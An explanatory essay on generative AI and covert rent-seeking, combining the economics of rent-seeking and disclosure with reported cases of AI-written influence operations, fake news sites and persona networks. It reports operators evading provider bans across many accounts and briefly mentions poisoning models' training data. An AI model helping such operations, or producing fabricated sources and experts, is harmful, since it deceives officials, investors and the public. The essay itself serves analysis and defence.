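# How generative AI enables covert rent-seeking through false news, market rumours and fabricated expert sources

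## What are rent-seeking and information asymmetry?

Christopher Woolcott forged a takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company in which he held shares, and stood to profit if the bid was announced and the share price rose, according to *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences relating to fake takeover*, a September 2026 notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). This is a form of rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture existing wealth instead of creating new wealth. Rent-seeking is covert when the rent-seeker hides something from the people he hopes to influence: where the information comes from, whose interest lies behind it, or the fact that it is false. Generative AI (models that produce new text, images, audio or video on request) can supply the false news, invented expert or imaginary supporters for such a scheme. Economic rent and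 information asymmetry, two ideas much older than the technology, explain why the scheme is profitable and why the damage can be larger than what the victims lose.

### Rent and the cost of chasing it

Economic rent is income above what is needed to bring a resource into use. It has little to do with what a tenant pays a landlord. Suppose a taxi driver would work for 150 a day, but earns 200 because the city caps the number of taxi licences. The extra 50 is rent. The driver does no more work for it, and passengers pay it because the cap keeps other drivers out.

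Economists long thought that rents of this kind did little harm to society as a whole. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and nobody recovers the value of those lost purchases. Other customers keep buying and pay more. Economists counted the extra they pay as a transfer, since the monopolist gains what the customers lose. They counted only the lost purchases as a cost, and their estimates of it were tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates that put the cost of monopoly in the United States at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. Estimates for tariffs were small too. These results were awkward for economists, who had denounced monopolies and tariffs for generations. In 1962 the economist Robert Mundell warned that without a rethink "someone will inevitably draw the conclusion that economics has ceased to be important".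 Tullock quoted this remark in 1967 when he offered his own answer in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*.

Tullock argued that the transfer has a cost because people spend money to get it. Suppose a firm in a competitive industry earns roughly nothing beyond its costs, but would make a monopoly profit of $100 if its rivals disappeared. If it can make them disappear by spending $99, for example on lobbying for protection, it should. Its accounts will then show a gain of $1, and a statistician looking at that figure will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters. But customers are paying the full $100, and $99 worth of labour and materials has gone into keeping rivals out.

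Theft works the same way, which is why Tullock included it in his paper. It matters to economists even though stealing ten dollars leaves the combined wealth of thief and victim unchanged. As Econlib, an online economics library, explains, if stealing pays better than washing dishes, some people will stop washing dishes and steal. Tullock also counted the money potential victims spend on things like locks, which produce nothing except protection from thieves. A referee for the *American Economic Review*, which rejected the paper as wrong, advised him to cut the passage on theft before submitting it elsewhere. He kept it, and the journal that finally accepted the paper added the word "theft" to the title.

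The term "rent seeking" came later, in Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*. Krueger described the same waste in countries that rationed imports by licence, and used the term for the competition for licences. An import licence was valuable because its holder could buy at the world price and sell at the much higher price at home. Where the government handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building more plant even if its existing plant stood partly idle, though neither output nor the total number of licences would rise. Where officials decided case by case, firms paid for trips to the capital, moved there, or hired the officials' relatives.

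Krueger also showed how to put a figure on the waste. In her model people can farm, distribute imports or chase import licences, and they move between these until the average income in distribution and licence-chasing together has fallen to the farm wage. Some invented numbers make the result easy to see. Say the farm wage is 1, the permitted imports need 100 workers to distribute them, and distribution brings in 300 because imports are scarce. The rent is 300 minus the 100 that those workers could have earned on farms, so 200. People will keep leaving the farms until 300 of them share the 300. A hundred would have been enough to do the work. The other 200 have stopped growing food worth 200, which is exactly the value of the rent. (If each worker who goes back to farming adds less than the one before, the rent somewhat overstates the loss.)

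Her estimates of real rents were far larger than the old figures for monopoly. For India in 1964, she estimated rents of 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, most of it from import licences. For Turkey, she used a sample covering about a tenth of 1968 imports. Those goods cost 1,443 million lira by the time they cleared customs and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup for their ordinary costs, she valued the licences at about 1,404 million. Scaled up to all imports, that was around 15 percent of Turkey's national product.

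These figures are rough, as Krueger said, and they measure rents rather than waste. Rents are a loss to society only insofar as people use up resources competing for them. If a government gave every licence to the same few families and nobody could do anything about it, the result would be unfair, but little effort would go into competing for licences. Krueger thought that competition was likely with prizes so large, though she conceded that its extent was close to impossible to observe. She also argued that a bribe is more than a harmless transfer from a firm to an official, because bribes make official posts more attractive. More people then get the degrees these posts require and sit unemployed while they wait for a post, so the competition still uses up people's time.

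### A contest for a prize of 100

How much of a rent gets wasted depends on the competition for it. For example, two rivals might want a prize worth 100. Each decides how much to spend, and the loser gets nothing back. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so one that spends 30 against the other's 10 wins three times out of four.

If one side spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first can expect to end up with

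100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Raising *x* is worthwhile as long as one more unit of spending adds more than one unit of expected winnings. It adds 100*y* / (*x* + *y*)², so spending stops rising when this equals 1. Because the rivals are alike, *x* and *y* end up equal, the condition becomes 100 / (4*x*) = 1, and each spends 25. Against a rival who spends 25, spending 25 leaves an expected gain of 25, compared with about 24.5 from spending 30 and about 24.4 from spending 20.

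Together the rivals have spent 50 to decide who receives a prize of 100 that existed before they began. Both would do better if they agreed to spend 1 each, since each would still win half the time. But the agreement would not hold, because the best reply to a rival who spends 1 is to spend 9, which wins nine times out of ten and gives an expected net gain of 81. With ten competitors, each spends 9 and the group wastes 90. As the number grows, the waste approaches the whole prize, which is what Krueger found when anyone could compete.

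The arithmetic is the same whether the rivals spend their money on honest advocates or on forgers, although a tool that makes forgery cheaper lets them buy more of it. Krueger noted that much of the competition for rents is legal, and that most people engaged in it do not think of themselves as rent-seekers. She was writing about rents that government restrictions create, so a forged takeover bid would not count under her narrow usage. Tullock's broader argument covers any spending on getting what other people already have, including theft, so it also covers stock market fraud.

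### Knowing more, or making others know less

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision or trade knows something relevant that the other does not. Fraud relies on it because a fraudster, unlike a thief, has to get the victim to believe something and hand over the money.

Used-car sales are a familiar example of information asymmetry. Suppose a sound car of a certain model is worth 8,000, one with a failing gearbox is worth 5,000, and half of those for sale have the fault. Each owner knows which kind she has, but a buyer who cannot tell will offer about the average, 6,500. If the owner of a faulty car accepts, she receives 1,500 more than an informed buyer would have paid. That 1,500 is her information rent, the gain she makes from knowing something the buyer does not, and the buyer loses the same amount. The owner of a sound car is also worse off, because the offer is 1,500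 less than her car is worth.

People in a market like this can gain an advantage by learning more or by making the other side know less. A buyer who pays a mechanic to inspect the gearbox does it for his own benefit, but the inspection turns up a fact about the car and may save him from a breakdown. An owner who forges a clean service history can raise the offer for a bad car from 6,500 to 8,000 without learning anything new about it. The forgery leaves the buyer worse informed, because he had correctly put the chance of a fault at one in two and is now confident that a bad car is sound.

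Fabrication means making false information, or a false source for information, and presenting it as real. It belongs with the second way, but unlike the car's owner, a fabricator does not need to start with a secret. Someone who forges a takeover bid may know no more about the company's oil fields or accounts than any other shareholder. The only relevant thing he knows that they do not is that there is no bidder. Because he created that asymmetry himself, he can do the same with a company, drug or regulation about which he has no inside knowledge.

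Two of the costs follow Tullock's account of theft. The forger's time produces nothing of value, and buyers who have heard about forged service histories start paying to have the documents checked, much as people pay for locks to keep out thieves. People who believe the forgery also make bad decisions with other resources, a cost with no close equivalent in the theft of ten dollars. The car buyer, for example, may sell a reliable old car to make room for the bad one.

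### Mistakes and fabrications

Generative AI matters here because much of the evidence people use to judge a claim is text and images, such as a letter from a bank, a press report, a scientific abstract or the photograph beside an expert's name. A model can produce any of these in the expected style, and the style does not reveal whether the content is true. The model's role in a scheme may be minor. Woolcott told investigators he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance", according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026).

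Models also produce falsehoods that nobody asked for. Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT had wrongly described him as the killer of his own children. Nobody had planned the claim or stood to gain from it. By contrast, *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023) describes the arrest of a person whom police accused of using ChatGPT to fabricate a story about a train crash.

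Fabrication can be hard to distinguish from gross carelessness because the difference depends on what the writer knew. Fortune (2024) described a Wyoming newspaper reporter whose stories contained quotations that a chatbot appeared to have invented, including some attributed to the state's governor. A story about a poaching case quoted a wildlife official and a prosecutor as if from a news release, but there was no release, and their agencies did not know where the quotations had come from. The reporter presented false quotations as real, but the published stories do not show whether the reporter knew they were false.

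A model's mistakes do not become more frequent because a share price or a subsidy is at stake. Deliberate fabrication, by contrast, increases with the potential gain, just as spending increases with the prize in the contest for 100. Fabrication should therefore be most common where a false belief is worth the most to someone, so an error rate measured on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how much fabrication to expect.

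Deceiving people is most profitable when they control money or rules. Traders are the most obvious target, because a rumour that leads them to buy or sell changes the price, and someone who traded beforehand can profit from the change. People who rely on expert opinion are another target. They trust a doctor, an engineer or a published paper because they cannot check the substance themselves, so a fabricator who can convincingly fake the expert does not need to persuade them on the merits. Officials are a third target, because they still grant the licences and protections that Krueger wrote about. When they consult the public before making a rule, they have to judge whether the respondents are real people.

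## How does fabricating information differ from lobbying and from withholding data?

Zhang and Zhang (2025) say in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* that rent-seekers once worked mostly in the open and that generative AI now helps them work in secret. Traditional rent-seeking, they write, "typically involves overt activities such as lobbying or restricting access to valuable data". The newer, covert kinds they list include fake news, market rumours, counterfeit expert opinion in the form of synthetic papers and technical reports, and tampering with AI models, for instance by slipping false data into their training data. They use these claims as a premise for an economic model and offer no history or cases to support them.

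Lobbying, withholding data and fabricating information differ in what the rent-seeker does to the evidence, which is a separate matter from how visible the rent-seeker is. Suppose a manufacturer wants an official to leave its pesticide on the market. It can lobby by sending its own scientists to argue that the product is safe, withhold data by not disclosing an unfavourable study, or fabricate evidence by submitting a reassuring study from a toxicologist who does not exist.

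| | Open lobbying | Withholding data | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The official hears more of one side's case | True evidence goes missing | False evidence sits among the true |
| Can she see the interested party? | Yes | Yes, if she knows who holds the data | No, because the study seems to come from someone else |
| Can she discount the message? | Yes, because she knows who is paying | Yes, if she knows that something is missing | Only by trusting all similar studies less |
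| Who else loses? | Rivals who cannot afford lobbyists | Anyone else who could have used the data | Honest researchers, whose studies now count for less |

Farm workers may suffer from a bad decision whichever method the manufacturer uses, but the loss to honest researchers is more specific to fabrication. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) treat false content as a public bad because, like pollution, it harms people who had no part in making it. They add that people put too little effort into correcting it because correction is a public good.

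### A worked example

For example, an official setting a subsidy for a new factory needs to estimate how many jobs it will create. Before reading anything, she expects 1,000, and estimates like hers are typically off by about 100. In units of 100 jobs, her estimate is 10 and its variance (the average squared error) is 1. An honest report on the factory is also typically off by about 100 jobs, so its noise has variance 1.

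She should move from her own estimate towards the report by a fraction equal to

prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

Here that is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. If the report's figure is 12, her estimate becomes 11. Reading the report also cuts her variance by the same fraction, to 0.5.

Suppose the firm's lobbyist writes the report instead, and everyone knows that he always adds 300 jobs. He writes 15, she subtracts 3, and her estimate is 11 as before, with the same remaining variance of 0.5. As Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) write in *Truth and Deception*, "a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational receiver". They distinguish lying, which is saying something untrue by the agreed meaning of the words, from deception, which is leaving the reader with a false belief. The lobbyist's 15 is a lie, but it deceives nobody. If he wrote the true figure of 12, he would deceive her, because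 she would take it to mean 9.

If the firm withholds the report, she stays at 10 and her variance stays at 1.

Fabrication is harder to deal with because she does not know the size or direction of the change. The firm wants to push the figure up, while a rival seeking the subsidy for itself wants to push it down. She knows that people tamper with reports like this one, but not who changed it or how. If the unknown shift averages zero and has a variance of 2, the noise in the report has a variance of 1 + 2 = 3. The right weight on the report then drops from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and her remaining variance is 0.75. A report of 12 now moves her estimate only to 10.5.

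The fabricator is in a better position than the official because he knows how much he changed the figure and can correct for it. Suppose the honest figure was 10 and he added 2. The official's estimate is then 10.5. The fabricator knows that the best estimate is still 10, and his remaining variance is 0.5, as hers would have been with an honest report. If the subsidy depends on her estimate, his information rent is the amount she pays for 50 jobs that nobody has reason to expect.

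Fabrication also reduces the influence of honest reports. If a careful consultant correctly finds that the factory will create 1,200 jobs, his report also raises the policymaker's estimate only to 1,050, when it should have raised it to 1,100. Open lobbying does not have this effect, because she can correct the lobbyist's figure and leave the consultant's alone.

By these numbers, the official is better off with a doctored report than with none. Her variance is 0.75, compared with 1 when the firm withholds the report, because a doctored report still contains some truth. But this depends on her knowing how common tampering is. If she trusts the report as she used to and gives it a weight of 0.5, her average squared error is 1, the same as if she had read nothing. With any wider shift, trusting the report this much would leave her worse off than having no report, which withholding cannot do.

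### Why silence can look suspicious

The figure of 1 for withholding applies if the official draws no conclusion from the missing report. But if she knows the firm has one, she should wonder why she has not seen it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or make a vague statement, but he cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. He gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well give the true number. Economists call this unravelling,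 because the seller with the best box speaks up, then the seller with the next best has to, and so on down to the worst.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer considers the salesman's motives and assumes that anything he leaves out is bad, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom noted that the buyer must be able to check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know". In another version of the model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones, much as lobbyists do with studies.

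Real readers are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers did not treat silence as a bad enough sign, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes.

When a manager stays silent, even a perfectly rational reader may not be able to tell whether he is hiding bad news or has no news. Investors have to price both possibilities together, so managers with bad news can hide among those with no news. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) add a news report that may be accurate or worthless, where nobody outside the firm can tell which. They find that managers then disclose less than they would without the report. The market does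 not necessarily end up with less information overall, because the news may be true.

The unravelling argument assumes that sellers tell the truth, so it does not apply to fabrication. If a seller with six apples can print "100" on the box, a seller with 100 apples can no longer prove how many he has by printing the same label. The official in the pesticide case also has no silence to be suspicious of, because she expected a study and received one. Milgrom's buyer protects himself by considering the salesman's motives, but the official does not know a salesman is involved, because the study appears to come from an independent toxicologist.

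Grossman did consider false claims. He argued that when buyers can easily check a claim after the sale, an honest seller will guarantee it, so buyers should treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. This works for apples and for the weight of a diamond, but it works badly for a rumour, because the person who started it is not selling anything to the people who hear it, and they often don't know who he is. Someone who forges documents may also forge the guarantee.

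Other people's silence can still expose a fabrication. In the model by Frenkel and colleagues, a manager with very good news always announces it. So if a glowing report about the firm appears and she has not confirmed it, investors conclude that it is false and ignore it. A fabricated story is therefore weakest when an identifiable person would have been eager to confirm it if it were true.

For a long time economists focused mostly on withholding. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet recall that before social media their field assumed people told nothing but the truth, though not necessarily the whole truth. That assumption underlies the unravelling results, but it was not quite universal, since Bertomeu and Cheynel cite models of misreporting from as early as 1989.

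### Confusion without bias

Lobbyists usually want people to believe something in particular, but for some purposes it is enough to leave people unsure what to believe. *Creating Confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2018) models a politician who wants to prevent people from making informed decisions. According to a summary of the version published in 2021, the politician knows the true state of the world, while citizens start with the same beliefs about it and each receive a separate, imperfect signal. The citizens want their actions to fit the truth, and the politician, who wants them not to fit, can interfere with the signals at a cost.

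The citizens are rational and know what he is doing, so he cannot bias their beliefs on average. If he could, they would notice the pattern and correct for it, as the official corrects for the lobbyist's 300 jobs. But his interference still makes their signals noisier, which is all he wants, because it makes their beliefs less accurate in each case even though they are right on average. The same is true of the official with the doctored report. Her errors cancel out over many factories, but the fabricator knows which ones she overpays for and which she underpays for.

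Edmond and Lu use the model to interpret the rise of social media, which they take to have both given people better information to begin with and made manipulation easier. The official's example can show how these effects offset each other. Suppose better sources cut the noise variance in an honest report from 1 to 0.5. Without tampering, her remaining variance would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Tampering with a variance of 0.5 would bring it back to 0.5 and cancel the improvement. Tampering with a variance of 2 would raise it to 0.71, so she would know less than she did with the old sources and no tampering.

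In their model, if the cost of manipulation falls below a critical level, the politician gains and the citizens lose, despite their better information. If the cost falls but stays above that level, and the citizens are well enough coordinated, manipulation leaves him worse off. He would then pay to commit to leaving the signals alone, but he cannot make that promise credible, so citizens still expect him to interfere.

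Reading more reports would not solve the official's problem if one fabricator has shifted them all by the same unknown amount, because they are then in effect copies of one doctored source. Ten honest reports with independent errors would reduce her variance to about 0.09. If the ten share a shift, again with a variance of 2, her variance is about 0.68, and even a thousand reports would leave it above two thirds.

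Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) show in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that confusion can last when readers are unsure of both the facts and the sender's honesty. A sender who wants readers to act wrongly chooses messages that an honest sender could plausibly have sent if the facts were different. In equilibria of this kind, readers still disagree about the facts after infinitely many messages. This result is more pessimistic than that of *Creating Confusion*, where beliefs are at least right on average.

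### Was the older kind overt?

The tobacco industry shows that earlier rent-seekers worked only partly in the open. In January 1954 American cigarette companies signed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that questioned the evidence linking smoking to cancer and promised to fund research. Their purpose was less public. Someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", a strategy very close to that of the politician in *Creating Confusion*. The companies needed only to keep smokers unsure whether cigarettes were safe, not to persuade them that they were. In 2006 an American federal judge found that the major companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

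The tobacco industry also withheld information covertly. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive. Smokers could not hold the company's silence against it, as Grossman's buyers would, because they did not know the memo existed. In 1994 the company's chief executive was one of seven tobacco executives who told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive.

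Restricting access to data is overt when people know that the data exist, as with a database behind a paywall, and covert when they do not. It works best when covert, so it is a poor example of an overt activity. Zhang and Zhang expect the rewards for withholding to shrink as generative AI makes information more available. That seems plausible for facts that others can find out for themselves, but much less plausible for a firm's own unpublished test results, which no model can retrieve from public sources.

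Lobbying also has a long covert tradition. The National Smokers Alliance, which presented itself in the 1990s as a movement of ordinary smokers, started with money from the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Making an organised, paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion is called astroturfing. By the 2016 US presidential election, years before ChatGPT, troll farms were running large numbers of fake accounts in the names of ordinary people. Economists had studied covert influence too. Stone (2011), in *A signal-jamming model of persuasion*, modelled policy research paid for by interest groups.

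A front group affects the official's estimate much as a fabricator does. Suppose she receives a report from a citizens' group that is equally likely to be independent or working for the firm. An independent group adds nothing to the figure, and a paid one adds 200 jobs. She can subtract the average bias of 100, but the uncertainty about who is paying acts as extra noise with a variance of 1. The weight she should give the report falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, and her remaining variance rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the group is independent, she subtracts 100 jobs that it never added. If the paid group had named its sponsor, none of this would have happened, even if the rest of its report had been the same.

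The penalty for false statements matters more when readers do not know what the sender stands to gain. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's main model, where readers do know, a heavier penalty reduces exaggeration but also makes messages less informative, because it ties the sender to an imperfect official language. In their version where the stake is unknown, the penalty also reduces the noise caused by that uncertainty and can make messages more informative.

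Much of the harm that Zhang and Zhang attribute to new covert methods comes from hiding the interest behind a message, which people did for decades without AI. Their contrast holds up only for fabrication itself. An open lobbyist can win because his argument is good or his client is powerful, and a firm that openly refuses to release data may get away with it. Fabrication has to be covert, because a forged study has no effect on people who know it is forged. It is also available to people who have no data to withhold. The cigarette companies had to pay real scientists for decades to keep their doubts respectable. If generative AI marks a break with that history, it is because it removes much of the expense.

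## What does generative AI change about the cost of fabrication?

Whoever runs a disinformation campaign has to write the material, reword it so the copies don't match, translate it, invent people to publish it, get it in front of readers, and keep it online once platforms or journalists become suspicious. Generative AI makes writing, rewording and translating very cheap. It helps somewhat with inventing people, does little to bring in readers, and can make a campaign either harder or easier to catch.

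### Six costs

Producing disinformation in volume used to take a large staff. Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is only two or three items per employee per week, so either the count misses much of their output or they spent most of their time on other work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single operator in Bangladesh who used a program to generate false news with Claude, the company's AI model. Each request was for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions, and the operator produced at least 300 invented stories this way.

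*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that post one message repeatedly from many accounts, which works partly because people tend to believe what they have heard before. Anyone can search for identical wording, but a model can phrase the message differently for every account, so the campaign can repeat it without leaving matching text. Rewording does not always hide the connection. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that used Claude to rewrite the same stories with opposite slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

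LKM's sites published in about 20 languages, which would once have meant hiring translators. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a working paper, found AI useful for communicating across languages and formats, and for evading detection. Bad translation can still give fabricators away. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a self-styled expert institute with a website. An article on the site, which OpenAI's models had not written, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

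A model can generate a face and a biography for an invented reporter in seconds, but the reporter's account still needs time to build up a history. Anthropic linked a network of about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia, to an Istanbul technology company. The network's operators ran each account for a while before using it, to make it look real, and kept changing its internet address. Software did much of this work, but the operators still needed the accounts and addresses, and had to wait before putting the accounts to use.

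Generating text with a model also does not ensure that anyone reads it. Among the influence operations in Anthropic's report, those that supplied content to state media reached the widest genuine audiences. These outlets included a radio station in the Central African Republic that the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded in 2017.

To get past checks, operators ask models to remove signs that a text was written by a foreigner or a machine. But a careless operator may publish the model's notes with the article, and the company that runs the model can see the requests. The operator in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts to evade Anthropic.

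Invented numbers show how these costs add up. Suppose each fake used to cost 100, and AI cuts the cost of writing, rewording and translating tenfold:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30 | 3 |
| Rewording | 10 | 1 |
| Translating | 10 | 1 |
| Inventing identities | 10 | 4 |
| Distributing | 25 | 25 |
| Surviving checks | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The total cost falls by a little more than half. Each fake would cost 41 even if text were free. A campaign saves more if it needs a lot of text in many languages, and less if it depends on well-established accounts.

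Large operations still look expensive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in the same update, called one Chinese police effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

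### When a model is cheaper than a writer

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models the cost of short social media posts to test whether AI saves propagandists money. Some people doubted it would, since propagandists' writers were already cheap to hire and someone would still have to check the AI's output.

Suppose a writer earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, so each post costs 40 cents. (Musser's average was 44 cents, based mostly on press reports and job adverts for Russian operations.) If she instead reviews a language model's drafts, and can review six in the time it takes to write one post, each draft costs about 7 cents of her time and perhaps 1 cent for the model. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 10 cents. If only one in ten is usable, each costs about 77 cents, which is more than writing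 it herself.

The model saves money roughly when the reviewer's speed-up is greater than the number of drafts needed to find a good one. Musser did not know the true speed-up, so he ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing at random a speed-up between two and ten, along with wages and the other unknowns. On average, AI started to save money once a quarter of its output was usable. With three quarters usable, a propagandist would save about $3 million on 10 million posts, or roughly two thirds of the cost of writing them, with a 95 percent interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

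AI companies can raise the cost of producing propaganda by monitoring for abuse and closing accounts, but Musser found that the effect is small when propagandists can download another model and run it themselves. If the downloadable model is 90 percent as reliable as the company's, even the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of those 10 million posts.

These estimates are for the models of early 2023 and mostly assume that a person approves every post. Without human approval, Musser put the cost at about 1 cent instead of 44. The operator in Bangladesh let a program run largely without such supervision. But Musser counted only the cost of content, and noted that maintaining many accounts often costs more.

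### Cheaper fakes in a contest

In the contest for a prize of 100, rent-seekers spend the same amount on fabrication when it becomes cheaper, so they make more fakes.

Let each rival choose how many fakes to make, at a cost of *c* each, with a chance of winning equal to its share of all the fakes. If a rival makes *x* and the others together make *y*, it can expect to end up with

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *cx*,

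where *V* is the prize. One more fake adds *Vy* / (*x* + *y*)² to its expected winnings, and it stops when this equals *c*. With *n* equal rivals, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each makes

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1) / (*n*²*c*).

Each rival's spending is *c* times this, or *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*², which does not depend on the cost of a fake. For example, two rivals for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. If a fake costs 1, they make 25 each, and if it costs 0.1, they make 250 each. Their chances of winning are the same in both cases, but the official deciding between them faces 500 fakes instead of 50.

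The result is different if only one of the two gets the tenfold cut. She then makes ten times as many fakes as her rival, and her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 10/11. Both spend less than before, about 8.3 each, because the rival has little hope of catching up and she has little need to outspend him. Her expected gain rises from 25 to about 83, while his falls from 25 to less than 1. By Tullock's measure this contest is less wasteful, since total spending drops from 50 to about 17. But the loser may be the one with the better case. If he relies on real studies, and these cost as much as ever, he has one chance in eleven. (AI also makes honest work cheaper, so the gap may be smaller than this.)

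The cost of setting up also limits how many firms can compete. With two equal rivals, each can expect a net gain of 25 before paying for its accounts, websites and staff. With ten, each can expect only 1. There is therefore room for just two firms if setting up costs 25, and for ten if it costs 1. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, described something like this in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), saying that generative AI makes it so much cheaper to get started that many more firms can now sell influence.

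The cost of a whole campaign probably falls by less than a factor of ten, though. In the invented budget above, the total falls from 100 to 46, so equal rivals would make a little over twice as many fakes.

### A site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025; not the other paper of the same title) compares a real operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional and its articles were taken from elsewhere. Until September 2023 it copied them word for word from a few sites, mostly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September the wording suddenly became original, and one article that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

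The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. The researchers used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the change. The articles also covered a wider mix of topics after the switch.

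They then gave 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten written before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from. With so few articles, the study could have missed a small loss of quality.

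Wack and colleagues could not see the site's costs, and could not rule out that something else, such as its staff or budget, changed at the same time. AI probably didn't save much on writing either, because copying and pasting costs almost nothing. A more likely explanation is that AI gave the site more stories to use. Before the switch, it needed articles that already had the right slant, but afterwards it could have the model add hostility to NATO to a Fox News report, or translate Russian state media into English.

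Most of this material was only background. The site's purpose was to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

### More sites, and influence for hire

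NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, found 49 AI-written news sites in seven languages in its first count in 2023, iTnews reported in *AI powering clickbait news sites*. By 17 March 2026, NewsGuard had found 3,006, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues.

The two totals are not strictly comparable. Analysts compiled the first by searching for stock phrases that chatbots produce, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains. By 2026, NewsGuard was combining its analysts' work with a commercial AI detector (NewsGuard, 2026). The Decoder reported that the number of sites had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year requires an average of only about 125 new sites a month, so either growth had sped up sharply or the new detector was finding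 older sites that analysts had missed. Many of the sites exist to earn money from advertising, and their operators may not care what readers believe.

Companies that sell influence are closer to rent-seeking. According to Anthropic, LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles and changed its political slant to suit whoever was paying. Of these, 318 were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and they typically backed its government's position on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic saw signs that customers with a stake in that conflict had paid for these articles, but could not identify the customers.

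Anthropic found that a marketer in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The marketer used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands, so switching from a brand to the minister apparently took little more than a new topic and hashtags.

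OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI believes they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. ChatGPT wrote their comments, but they also planned how to build believable personas and keep spare accounts in case platforms closed others. The same report describes a separate network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked, apparently without using OpenAI's models to write the posts. OpenAI compares this attack with campaigns in 2022 against Lynas and other companies that planned to produce rare earths outside China. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant concluded that those campaigns aimed to protect China's hold on the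 market by damaging its competitors' reputations. ChatGPT came out that same year, so this kind of commercial attack was already possible without cheap AI text.

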